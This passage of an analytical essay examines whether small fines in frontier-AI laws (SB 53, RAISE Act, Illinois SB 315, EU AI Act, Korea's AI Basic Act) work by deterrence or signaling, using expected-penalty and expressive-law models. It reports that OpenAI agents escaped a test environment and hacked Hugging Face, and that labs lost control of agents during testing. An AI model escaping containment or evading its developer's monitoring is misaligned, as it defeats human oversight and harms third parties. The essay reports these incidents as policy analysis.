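# Do small fines for breaking AI rules work by signaling or by deterrence?

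## Which AI laws carry small fines, and how small are they?

Several governments now regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models, and most of these laws carry only small fines. California's law is the clearest example. It requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they guard against catastrophic risk, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

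These fines are civil penalties, which a court or agency orders an offender to pay to the state without a criminal conviction. A low-cap fine is one whose legal maximum is small compared with the offender's revenue or its gain from the breach. The purpose of such a fine is puzzling, because a company that thinks only about money could treat it as a minor business cost. Yet three American states have now written nearly the same cap into law. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reported that two of the companies subject to the cap, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the Illinois version as it went through the legislature.

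### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The law applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

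The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the law's duties. A large developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The law sets no standard for the content, so a developer could in principle publish a weak framework and still comply with the law by following it.

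With each new model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test for that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic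 risk, although reasonable statements made in good faith do not count.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a reprint of the penalty clause, lists four breaches that can lead to a fine: not publishing or transmitting a required document, making a forbidden misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so a customer or campaign group that spots a breach can only complain. The clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under this section.

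Releasing a dangerous model is not among the four breaches. The closest breach is a company's failure to follow its own framework, so the Attorney General enforces a standard that the company wrote. A company whose model killed people could still face ordinary lawsuits, separate from the fine. The clause also does not specify how to count violations. A year of missing documents might be one violation or a dozen, and how much the company could be fined in total depends heavily on the count.

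### How the caps fell

California's legislators first passed a bill with much larger fines. SB 1047, from 2024, would have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model if the model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fines started at roughly $10 million and $30 million and rose with the cost of training. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, though he said in his veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

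SB 53, the narrower successor, at first set tiered penalties of up to $10 million. By early September 2025, amendments had cut the maximum to $1 million. The Assembly committee listed the cut among more than a dozen changes that answered opponents' concerns. Another of those changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The summary of *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), by San Francisco Public Press reporter Jason Winshell, describes the law as "weakened after tech industry lobbying".

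The trade groups objected even to the lower figure. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote jointly that $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and would punish honest mistakes without deterring real harm. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty. The complaint is a little odd if money is all that is at stake. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue can owe the fine, and $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that. The complaint may have been routine bargaining, but companies may also dislike a public finding that they broke a safety law, whatever the size of the fine.

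Anthropic's main argument for SB 53 was that, without a legal duty, developers could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It said the bill would hold all of them to practices that Anthropic and several others already followed. The size of the fine had little to do with this argument, and Anthropic's letter to the committee mentioned monetary penalties only once, as the consequence of failing to keep published commitments.

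New York made the same cut a few months later. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, lowering the caps to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower penalties as part of that alignment, which could make compliance easier for companies regulated by several states.

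Uniformity was an issue because the Trump administration opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. New York's legislators gave their own reason for acting anyway in the findings that open the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill. They noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information. On that view, the law's purpose is to make disclosure standard, and a clear duty matters more than a large fine.

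Illinois then copied New York's fine amounts. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies its one big addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enrolled text of the bill, skipping the audit is a fifth finable breach, subject to the same caps as the rest. If the three states have between them created a de facto national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues, that standard includes the low cap.

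### The five laws compared

The European Union's AI Act is a useful comparison because its cap on fines is not low. The Act covers general-purpose models, the broad class that includes frontier models. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds documents or refuses access to a model, and the fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

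The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a model's risks and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. Its AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, so the Commission probably won't impose a fine near the maximum soon.

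South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is at the other extreme. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) converts to about $21,000. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the three breaches that lead directly to a fine: not telling users in advance about the use of AI, not appointing a local representative when the law requires one, and disobeying a corrective order. Operators of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may also have to run a risk management plan and report on it to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the ministry could fine them for failing to do so only if they disobeyed an order to correct the failure.

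Even that fine is unlikely for now, because the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life, according to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes the ministry's own documents, which describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

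The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic takes to bring in revenue equal to each maximum fine. The company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, or $1 million in roughly eight minutes.

| Law | In force | Maximum fine | Who acts | Time for Anthropic to take in that sum |
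|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, in court | 8 minutes; 23 minutes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General, in court | 8 minutes; 23 minutes |
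| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 11 days |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026; most fines deferred for at least a year | 30 million won (about $21,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT | 10 seconds |

New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day for operating without a filed disclosure statement (a form listing the developer's identity, owners and contacts), or $365,000 for a full year.

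Revenue is a rough measure of how much a fine matters. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and what matters to a company weighing a breach is the gain from it, which outsiders can't easily see. But the comparison does show a weakness of flat caps, which shrink relative to revenue as a company grows. In the third quarter of 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, and it took about an hour and a half to bring in $1 million. After one year of growth, the fine was less than a tenth as large relative to revenue. The European ceiling is a share of turnover, so it grows with the company.

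### Deterrence, expression and two kinds of signal

A fine can deter, meaning that people comply because the expected penalty (the chance of being caught and penalised, multiplied by the amount) exceeds the gain from the breach. A law can also have an expressive effect, meaning that it changes conduct through its message, apart from its sanctions. Many provisions in the American statutes could work only expressively. For example, legislators in both California and New York wrote into their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but neither state fines a developer for a lack of due care as such. The quoted words appear in Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the California bill, *California SB 53* (2025), and in the New York State Senate's text.

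People who say that small fines work "by signaling" can mean two things. The law's signal is what people learn from a law about risks, others' attitudes or what others will do. An engineer who reads in three states' statutes that a model evading its developer's control is a catastrophic risk learns that legislators take the danger seriously, and may expect rival companies to prepare for it too. The firm's signal is what outsiders learn about a company from its compliance. An investor or a prospective employee might read a detailed framework, or a clean Illinois audit, as evidence that the developer is careful.

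If the law's signal is so strong that every developer complies, compliance reveals very little about any one of them, because the careless companies have published their frameworks too. Compliance reveals more when many developers ignore the law because the fine is trivial, since the few that obey it stand out.

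## Would a small fine deter a company that only weighs costs and gains?

A $1 million fine can deter such a company from skipping cheap paperwork, but not from a breach that earns it tens of millions of dollars. This reasoning comes from the economics of crime, which treats breaking the law as a choice like any other.

### The expected-penalty model

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in some other way. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as murder and robbery, so it extends easily to a company deciding whether to skip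 a safety report.

In Becker's model, the number of offences depends on the chance of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a catch-all term for everything else, including people's willingness to break the law. Becker noted that education might make people more law-abiding and so reduce offences. In a pure deterrence account, that willingness is fixed and only the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment vary.

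Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, reduced the choice to one comparison. Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *f* the fine, and *p* the chance that the offender has to pay it. The offender breaks the rule if

*g* > *p* × *f*

and otherwise complies. The right-hand side is the expected penalty. The gain includes any money saved by not taking a precaution. This matters for AI developers, because much of what they could gain from breaking a safety rule is the cost of tests they don't run and weeks they don't wait.

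The comparison assumes that the offender is neutral about risk, so that a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million is as bad as losing $100,000 for certain. A smaller fine would be enough to deter an offender who dislikes risk. But $1 million is a small loss for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so the assumption is probably right here.

To work out how large a fine should be, Polinsky and Shavell start from the harm, *h*, that the breach causes. In one of their examples, a firm can either dump a pollutant or pay to take it to a disposal site. If the firm always has to pay a fine equal to the harm, it will dump the pollutant only when proper disposal would cost more than the damage. If the firm sometimes escapes the fine, the fine has to be larger to make up for it:

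*f* = *h* / *p*

The efficient fine equals the harm divided by the chance that a violator pays, so if half of violators pay, the fine is twice the harm. Polinsky and Shavell trace this formula to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and credit Becker with emphasising it.

The formula fails when the offender can't afford the efficient fine, because even taking everything the offender owns would deter too little. A legal cap has the same effect on a rich company, because the state can't impose a $100 million fine even if the company could pay it.

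### Two invented examples

Suppose that a developer faces a 50 percent chance of paying the full $1 million for any breach. The expected penalty is then $500,000.

Now suppose the developer could skip a required document that would cost $100,000 to prepare. Skipping it would cost $500,000 in penalties on average, so the developer writes the document. The fine would be enough at any chance of paying it above 10 percent. But this assumes the court imposes the maximum, and California's statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation. If a judge considered one missing document minor and fined the company $150,000, the expected penalty would be $75,000, and skipping the document would save money on average.

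The same developer could also release a new model a few weeks early by cutting short the safety tests that its framework promises. If the head start is worth $50 million and the expected penalty is still $500,000, the developer comes out $49.5 million ahead on average. To remove the profit, the fine would have to be $50 million divided by 0.5, or $100 million, a hundred times the cap. A gain of $50 million is a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic took in that much revenue about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

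Better enforcement can't make this fine a deterrent. Even if the state caught every early release, the developer would pay $1 million each time and keep $49 million. The table shows the smallest fine that would remove the profit from a breach.

| Gain from the breach | 10% chance of a penalty | 50% chance | Certain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million | $10 million | $2 million | $1 million |
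| $50 million | $500 million | $100 million | $50 million |

The $1 million cap is high enough to deter everything in the top row. It is high enough for the middle row only if the penalty is certain, and it is too low for the bottom row even then.

### The cap and the size of a catastrophe

In the second example, a $100 million fine would stop the early release. The efficient fine depends on the harm, so it could be higher or lower. The cap is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that helps define a catastrophe in SB 53. If a breach were certain to cause that much damage and half of such breaches led to a fine, the efficient fine would be $2 billion.

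Most safety breaches, however, only make a disaster more likely, and Polinsky and Shavell allow *h* to stand for expected harm. If an early release added a 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected harm would be $10 million and the efficient fine $20 million, assuming a 50 percent chance of a penalty. At those odds, a $1 million fine is large enough only if a breach adds at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of such a disaster. Many breaches, such as a late report, are probably that minor, but the same cap applies to a developer that ignores its own rule for when to stop training a dangerous model.

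An efficient fine might not stop the early release either. A developer that stood to gain $50 million would accept an expected penalty of $10 million, and in the model this is a good outcome because the gain is larger than the expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers object to counting an offender's gains as a benefit to society. Leaving those gains out would justify higher penalties, possibly high enough to stop the conduct altogether. The objection seems reasonable for catastrophic risks, since most of the people who would die wouldn't share in the developer's profits.

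The low cap also prevents a state from following Becker's advice on how to enforce a law cheaply. Catching offenders costs the state money, whereas raising a fine costs it almost nothing, so if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is a very high fine imposed rarely. A state with a $1 million cap has to catch nearly everyone instead, and even then the expected penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

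Companies may be more likely to be penalized when fines are low. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that severe penalties can make juries less willing to convict and lead offenders to try harder to avoid detection. A court might be more willing to impose $1 million than $100 million, and a developer might put less effort into hiding a breach. At most, this would double the chance of a penalty in the examples, from 50 to 100 percent, and the early release would still be very profitable.

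### How many violations is one breach?

Defenders of small fines can reply that a breach could cost a company more than $1 million, because the cap applies to each violation and a court might count one breach as several. Suppose the developer in the second example releases its model early and stays in breach for 100 days. A court that treated this as one violation could impose at most $1 million. If the developer had also failed to publish a report and made two misleading statements, a court could count four violations and impose up to $4 million. A court that counted each day of the early release as a separate violation could impose up to $100 million, which is the fine the example requires.

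California's courts have not yet settled how to count violations. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its latest coding model. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in penalties. Because the cap is $1 million per violation, that figure makes sense only if one release can involve several violations.

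Counting violations by the day may be hard to defend in court. A company's lawyers could argue that if California's legislators had wanted a daily penalty, they would have written one explicitly, as legislators in New York and Illinois did with their $1,000 daily charge.

Fining each incident separately could also produce a large total. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of these had been a critical safety incident that OpenAI failed to report, the maximum fine under SB 53 would have been more than $80 million. Most probably wouldn't qualify, because the statute's definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer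 in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

### Investigations and court orders

The same lawsuit shows what a company can face besides a fine. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

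These costs fit easily into the model. Let *q* be the chance of an investigation, *c* its cost to the company, and *r* the cost of whatever a court orders on top of the fine. The company now breaks the rule if

*g* > *q* × *c* + *p* × (*f* + *r*)

The company pays for lawyers and staff time even if the state never proves anything, so *q* can be much higher than *p*. Suppose the early release carries an 80 percent chance of an investigation that costs $10 million. This adds $8 million to the expected cost, and the $50 million gain still exceeds the total by $41.5 million. A court order would have to cost the company $83 million to cancel the remaining gain. An order that held back an important model for several weeks might well cost that much, so a developer could reasonably fear a judge's order far more than the fine.

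Having to give up profits deters less than it might seem to, because a company that hands back its whole gain is no worse off than if it had complied. Only the $1 million fine on top leaves it worse off. If the developer has to hand back the $50 million whenever it pays the fine, releasing early is still profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 98 percent.

It's hard to credit laws with small fines for these larger threats. The caption of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Florida also relied on general law when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida was seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages, a court order and the company's profits. A developer would face suits like these even if no state had passed a law on frontier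 AI.

SB 53 could still make such suits easier to win, because it forces developers to publish promises that a prosecutor can compare with their conduct. California already takes this approach in its complaint, where it accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also suggests that an investigation need not cost the company much, because OpenAI allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

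### Does certainty matter more than severity?

A 10 percent rise in the chance of a penalty deters a company that is neutral about risk exactly as much as a 10 percent rise in the fine. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the chance mattered more, but showed that in his model this is true only of offenders who like taking risks.

Later evidence mostly supports the judges. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which draws on an essay Nagin published in 2013, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". This research is about individual crime, however, and a company with a legal department may weigh its options differently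 from a burglar. The research also doesn't show that the size of a fine is irrelevant. The certainty of being caught deters burglars partly because they may go to prison, while an AI developer faces a fine of at most $1 million per violation.

The evidence on companies is thinner. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed it systematically in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) then pooled 80 estimates in *What Works?* from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combined treatments. Among the single treatments, only regulatory policy significantly deterred offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combined treatments consistently deterred both companies and individuals. They recommended regular inspections along with cooperation or education for the industry, and thought a mixture of interventions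 would probably work best.

So punishment alone had no clear effect on companies. This doesn't prove that large fines fail, because punitive sanctions are a broad category and a weak body of studies can miss a real effect. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), by the criminologist John Braithwaite, called the work diligent and systematic but pointed to limits in the studies behind most of the tests. The research organisation 3ie, which catalogues and grades reviews, has high confidence in Simpson and colleagues' review but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' article. In 2020, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson set out plans for an updated review in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*.

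If the pooled result is roughly right, Illinois has the most promising of the American laws, since its yearly audits are the closest thing to regular inspections. SB 53 has no audits, but it includes other ways of finding breaches, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation, though late amendments removed contractors from these protections. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from their published documents, but must keep the originals for five years.

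Another possibility is to penalise executives. *Jobs and Punishment*, an article about public attitudes to white-collar crime, cites evidence that the best way to deter corporate crime is to focus more on people at the top and less on fining companies. It also reports that prosecutors charge individuals in only 27 percent of cases where they make leniency agreements with companies. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to the developer, so an executive who approves a breach doesn't risk a personal fine under it.

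### What the model predicts for AI developers

A developer that only weighs costs and gains would probably comply with the duties to publish documents, which cost the least to meet. A framework or a transparency report costs little compared with a $1 million penalty, and a developer that doesn't publish one is likely to be penalized because anyone can see online that it is missing.

An incident report takes little effort to write, but sending it may set off an expensive investigation. The model therefore predicts that developers will report incidents that outsiders would discover anyway and will be tempted to stay quiet about the rest. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, so that incident would have been very hard to conceal. An incident that stayed inside a company's own network would be much easier to hide.

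The model's prediction is most worrying for the duty that matters most for safety, which is to follow the framework when doing so delays a valuable model. But a developer that cared only about money wouldn't necessarily break the rule, because it has a cheaper option. Polinsky and Shavell also analyse rules under which offenders pay only if they fall short of a standard set by the state. Under SB 53 the developer writes the standard, so it could openly weaken any testing promises it found inconvenient and release the model. It would do even better to write vague promises from the start.

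On this account, California's Attorney General would find few breaches of the costly duties even if the fine had no effect on safety. It would be more telling if a developer made specific, expensive promises and kept them when it could profit by dropping them, because it would need a reason other than a $1 million fine to do so.

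## How can a law change behaviour when its fine does not hurt?

Legal scholars and economists have proposed five reasons why a company might obey a law whose fine it could easily afford. The law may help companies coordinate, show them what other people approve of, warn them of a danger, draw on their staff's values and respect for law, or give careful companies a way to stand out. Each explanation depends on different conditions, so evidence can help tell them apart.

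### Coordination

Some rules work because everyone wants to do what everyone else is doing. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, imagines a country where drivers haven't settled on a side of the road. If the state tells people to drive on the right, each driver expects the others to keep right and does the same to avoid a crash, even without a fine.

McAdams, a law professor, took the idea of a focal point from the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is a solution that stands out so much that people converge on it without talking. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York City if they had made no arrangement. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. An announcement can also make an option stand out, and McAdams thinks laws are good at this because they are public and usually point to a single answer.

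The theory covers only situations where people would follow a rule if they expected others to. McAdams contrasts these with cooperation problems, where each person does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do. Solving those requires changing the payoffs, for example with a fine.

Suppose two rival developers must each decide whether to test a new model fully or rush it out. If both test, each earns $40 million, and if both rush, each earns $20 million. If only one rushes, the one that tests earns nothing. The outcome depends on how much a developer earns by rushing alone:

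- If it earns $30 million, each developer prefers to test as long as the other does. A law that requires testing could then work without any fine, provided each developer thinks the chance that its rival will obey is above two in three. An expected penalty of $1 million lowers that threshold only to about 63 percent.
- If it earns $60 million, each developer rushes whatever it expects of the other. An announcement can't help, and the expected penalty would have to exceed $20 million.

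Anthropic argued for SB 53 on the grounds that a legal duty would relieve the pressure to cut safety work to keep up with rivals. Without a large fine, that argument holds only if the race resembles the $30 million case, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

McAdams's theory has other critics. The legal scholar Mitu Gulati, reviewing his later book, pointed out that much the same stop signs work far better in some places than in others, which coordination alone doesn't explain. Eric Posner, in *Richard McAdams’ The Expressive Powers of Law*, complained that game-theoretic models of social norms seemed able to explain too much. The theory has some laboratory support. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found that messages highlighting one outcome tended to produce it even when players' interests conflicted. But *Coordinating in the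 Shadow of the Law* acknowledges that the effect is extremely hard to test in the field.

### Approval

The University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* describes a talk in which McAdams paired coordination with a second idea, that laws give people new information, including information about other people's opinions. People want approval but often misjudge what others approve of. Elected legislators have good reason to know, so a new law is evidence of public opinion. People who learn from it that others disapprove of what they do may change their behaviour.

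Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, turned the wish for approval into a formula. In simplified form, a person complies if

*v* + *y* + *μ* × (*H* − *S*) > *c*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, which for a company is also the gain from a breach, and *y* is the expected penalty. Pure deterrence includes only these two terms. The person's own concern to do the right thing is *v*. The average concern among people who comply is *H* (honor), and the average among people who don't is *S* (stigma). The weight *μ* is larger when more people are watching and when their opinion matters more.

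Suppose ten companies have scores for conscientiousness of 0, 30, 40, 42, 48, 52, 58, 60, 70 and 100. If only the company at 0 breaks a rule, the others average about 56, so the gap between honor and stigma is about 56. If the bottom five break it, the companies that comply average 68 and those that don't average 32, so the gap is only 36. If only the company at 100 complies, the gap is about 56 again.

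The pressure to comply is therefore strongest when nearly everyone complies or almost no one does. When nearly everyone complies, complying earns little credit, but a breach looks very bad. Bénabou and Tirole prove that this U-shape broadly holds whenever most people have middling scores and few have extreme ones.

A small fine can have a large effect when most companies already comply. If it persuades a few more to comply, the stigma on the rest gets worse, which persuades others. Suppose each $1 of pressure persuades enough companies to add 50 cents of reputational pressure on the rest. Those 50 cents then add another 25, and so on, so a $1 fine has the effect that a $2 fine would have if the stigma stayed the same. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that symbolic fines can change behaviour a lot where compliance is fairly cheap and easy to observe.

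Reputation can amplify a fine only so much. For a $1 million fine to outweigh a $50 million gain from an early release, it would have to deter the developer as much as a fine fifty times larger. If reputation does stop that release, it will be because a bad reaction from customers, staff or investors would cost the developer tens of millions, and they might react the same way without a fine.

Norms of this kind can take a long time to recover. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in England and Wales, where about 97 percent of people used to pay. The unpopular poll tax of 1990–93 raised evasion to about 15 percent. Evasion was still above its old level in 2009, long after a property-based tax had returned.

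A low fine might even help by showing that a norm is strong. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a legislator who knows that most people comply willingly can set a light penalty, and people who see it infer that only the disreputable break the rule. But the legislator in the model has a reason to send this message only when penalties are costly to use, and fining a rich company costs the state very little. With SB 53, California's legislators cut the cap on fines while answering opponents' concerns, so an informed reader might learn more from the low cap about the industry's bargaining power than about its morals.

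### News about danger

A law can also inform people about risks, a theory McAdams developed with the economist Dhammika Dharmapala. It draws on the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a majority of fairly well-informed people is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each of 101 legislators has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly whether something is dangerous, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. Someone less likely to be right than that majority would be sensible to take a ban as a warning.

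The assumption that legislators judge independently is doubtful, because they often follow their party or hear from the same lobbyists. A law also informs only people who know less than the legislature, and a developer's safety team usually knows more about its models than any legislator does. The law is therefore more useful as a warning to customers, insurers and investors, who could still change the developer's conduct if they began to ask harder questions.

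A warning also affects only people who have a reason to care. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, news that an activity greatly harms others motivates people only as much as they care about the consequences of their actions. A company that cares only about money would respond if the danger threatened its own business, for example through lawsuits.

The size of the fine is a serious problem for this theory, because a company may infer from a low fine that the harm is minor. Bénabou and Tirole show that a legislator who wants people to believe that a harm is large should set a tougher penalty than would otherwise be best, since people expect penalties to rise with harm. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to more than 50 deaths, but its maximum fine would suit a much smaller problem. How serious people think the harm is probably depends on whether they read the definition or only hear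 about the fine.

So a low fine can encourage compliance by suggesting that other people comply, or discourage it by suggesting that the harm is minor. Anyone who says that small fines work by sending a message has to specify which message people receive.

### Values and respect for law

A law might also change people's values, which the explanations so far leave alone. *Legal Innovation and the Compliance Paradox* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2008) summarises the theory of Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley, that citizens may come to hold the values a law expresses. For example, when restaurants ban smoking by law, a smoker who accepts the ban feels guilty about lighting up, a diner at the next table feels entitled to object, and strangers disapprove. These reactions enforce the law without the police. Cooter thought this worked best when a law matched values that people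 already held.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called people who try to change social norms "norm entrepreneurs", and *Lawmakers as Norm Entrepreneurs* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2008) applies the idea to legislators. The psychologist Tom Tyler offered a different account, in which people obey because they regard the law as legitimate. Someone who thinks an authority reached its decision fairly may comply with a rule they dislike. The two accounts differ on what happens after repeal, because a person who has adopted a law's values will keep acting on them, while someone who was only obeying the law has no reason to continue.

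Bénabou and Tirole cite an example of how much the authority behind a punishment can matter. Chen found that the British Army's executions of deserters in the First World War discouraged absences much less among Irish soldiers, who identified less with the army, than among British soldiers, and may even have increased absences among the Irish.

A company can't feel guilt, so these effects have to come through the people who work there. An engineer who sees a safety test as a legal duty may refuse to skip it, and a manager may hesitate to tell staff in writing to break the law. This requires staff to know and understand the rule. *The Expressive and Communicative Functions of Law* (Van der Burg, 2001) recounts the sociologist Vilhelm Aubert's study of a Norwegian law that was meant to protect housemaids but had hardly any practical effect. The public couldn't understand its language, its rules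 were too complex, and it provided no effective way to check on employers.

Schwitters argues in *How Law Matters* (2016) that laws with precise norms can have signal effects even when people accept them only lukewarmly. On that basis, a duty to publish a framework should have more effect than a legislative finding that developers ought to take due care, because the finding leaves everyone to decide what care means. Schwitters also argues that coercion and persuasion often work together, and that enforcement by other citizens matters as well as enforcement by the state.

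### Compliance as a company's signal

The explanations so far depend on what people learn from the law or feel towards it. Compliance can also reveal something about a company. The economist Michael Spence explained the basic idea in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, a degree can reveal ability even if the student learned nothing useful. Eric Posner later extended the idea to social norms, arguing that people accept the burden of following them to show that they are reliable partners. This works even if nobody believes in the norm. *Norms in Law and Economics* leaves Posner's model out of its definition of norms because the model doesn't depend on attitudes.

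A signal works only if it is much cheaper for careful developers to send than for careless ones. Suppose half of developers are careful, and customers will pay $20 million more to a developer they know is careful than to one they know is careless. If customers can't tell them apart, they pay every developer $10 million more than they would pay one they knew was careless.

Publishing a safety document costs a careful developer $100,000 and a careless one $200,000. Every developer publishes, because one that didn't would look careless and lose the $10 million. Customers learn nothing from the documents, with or without a fine.

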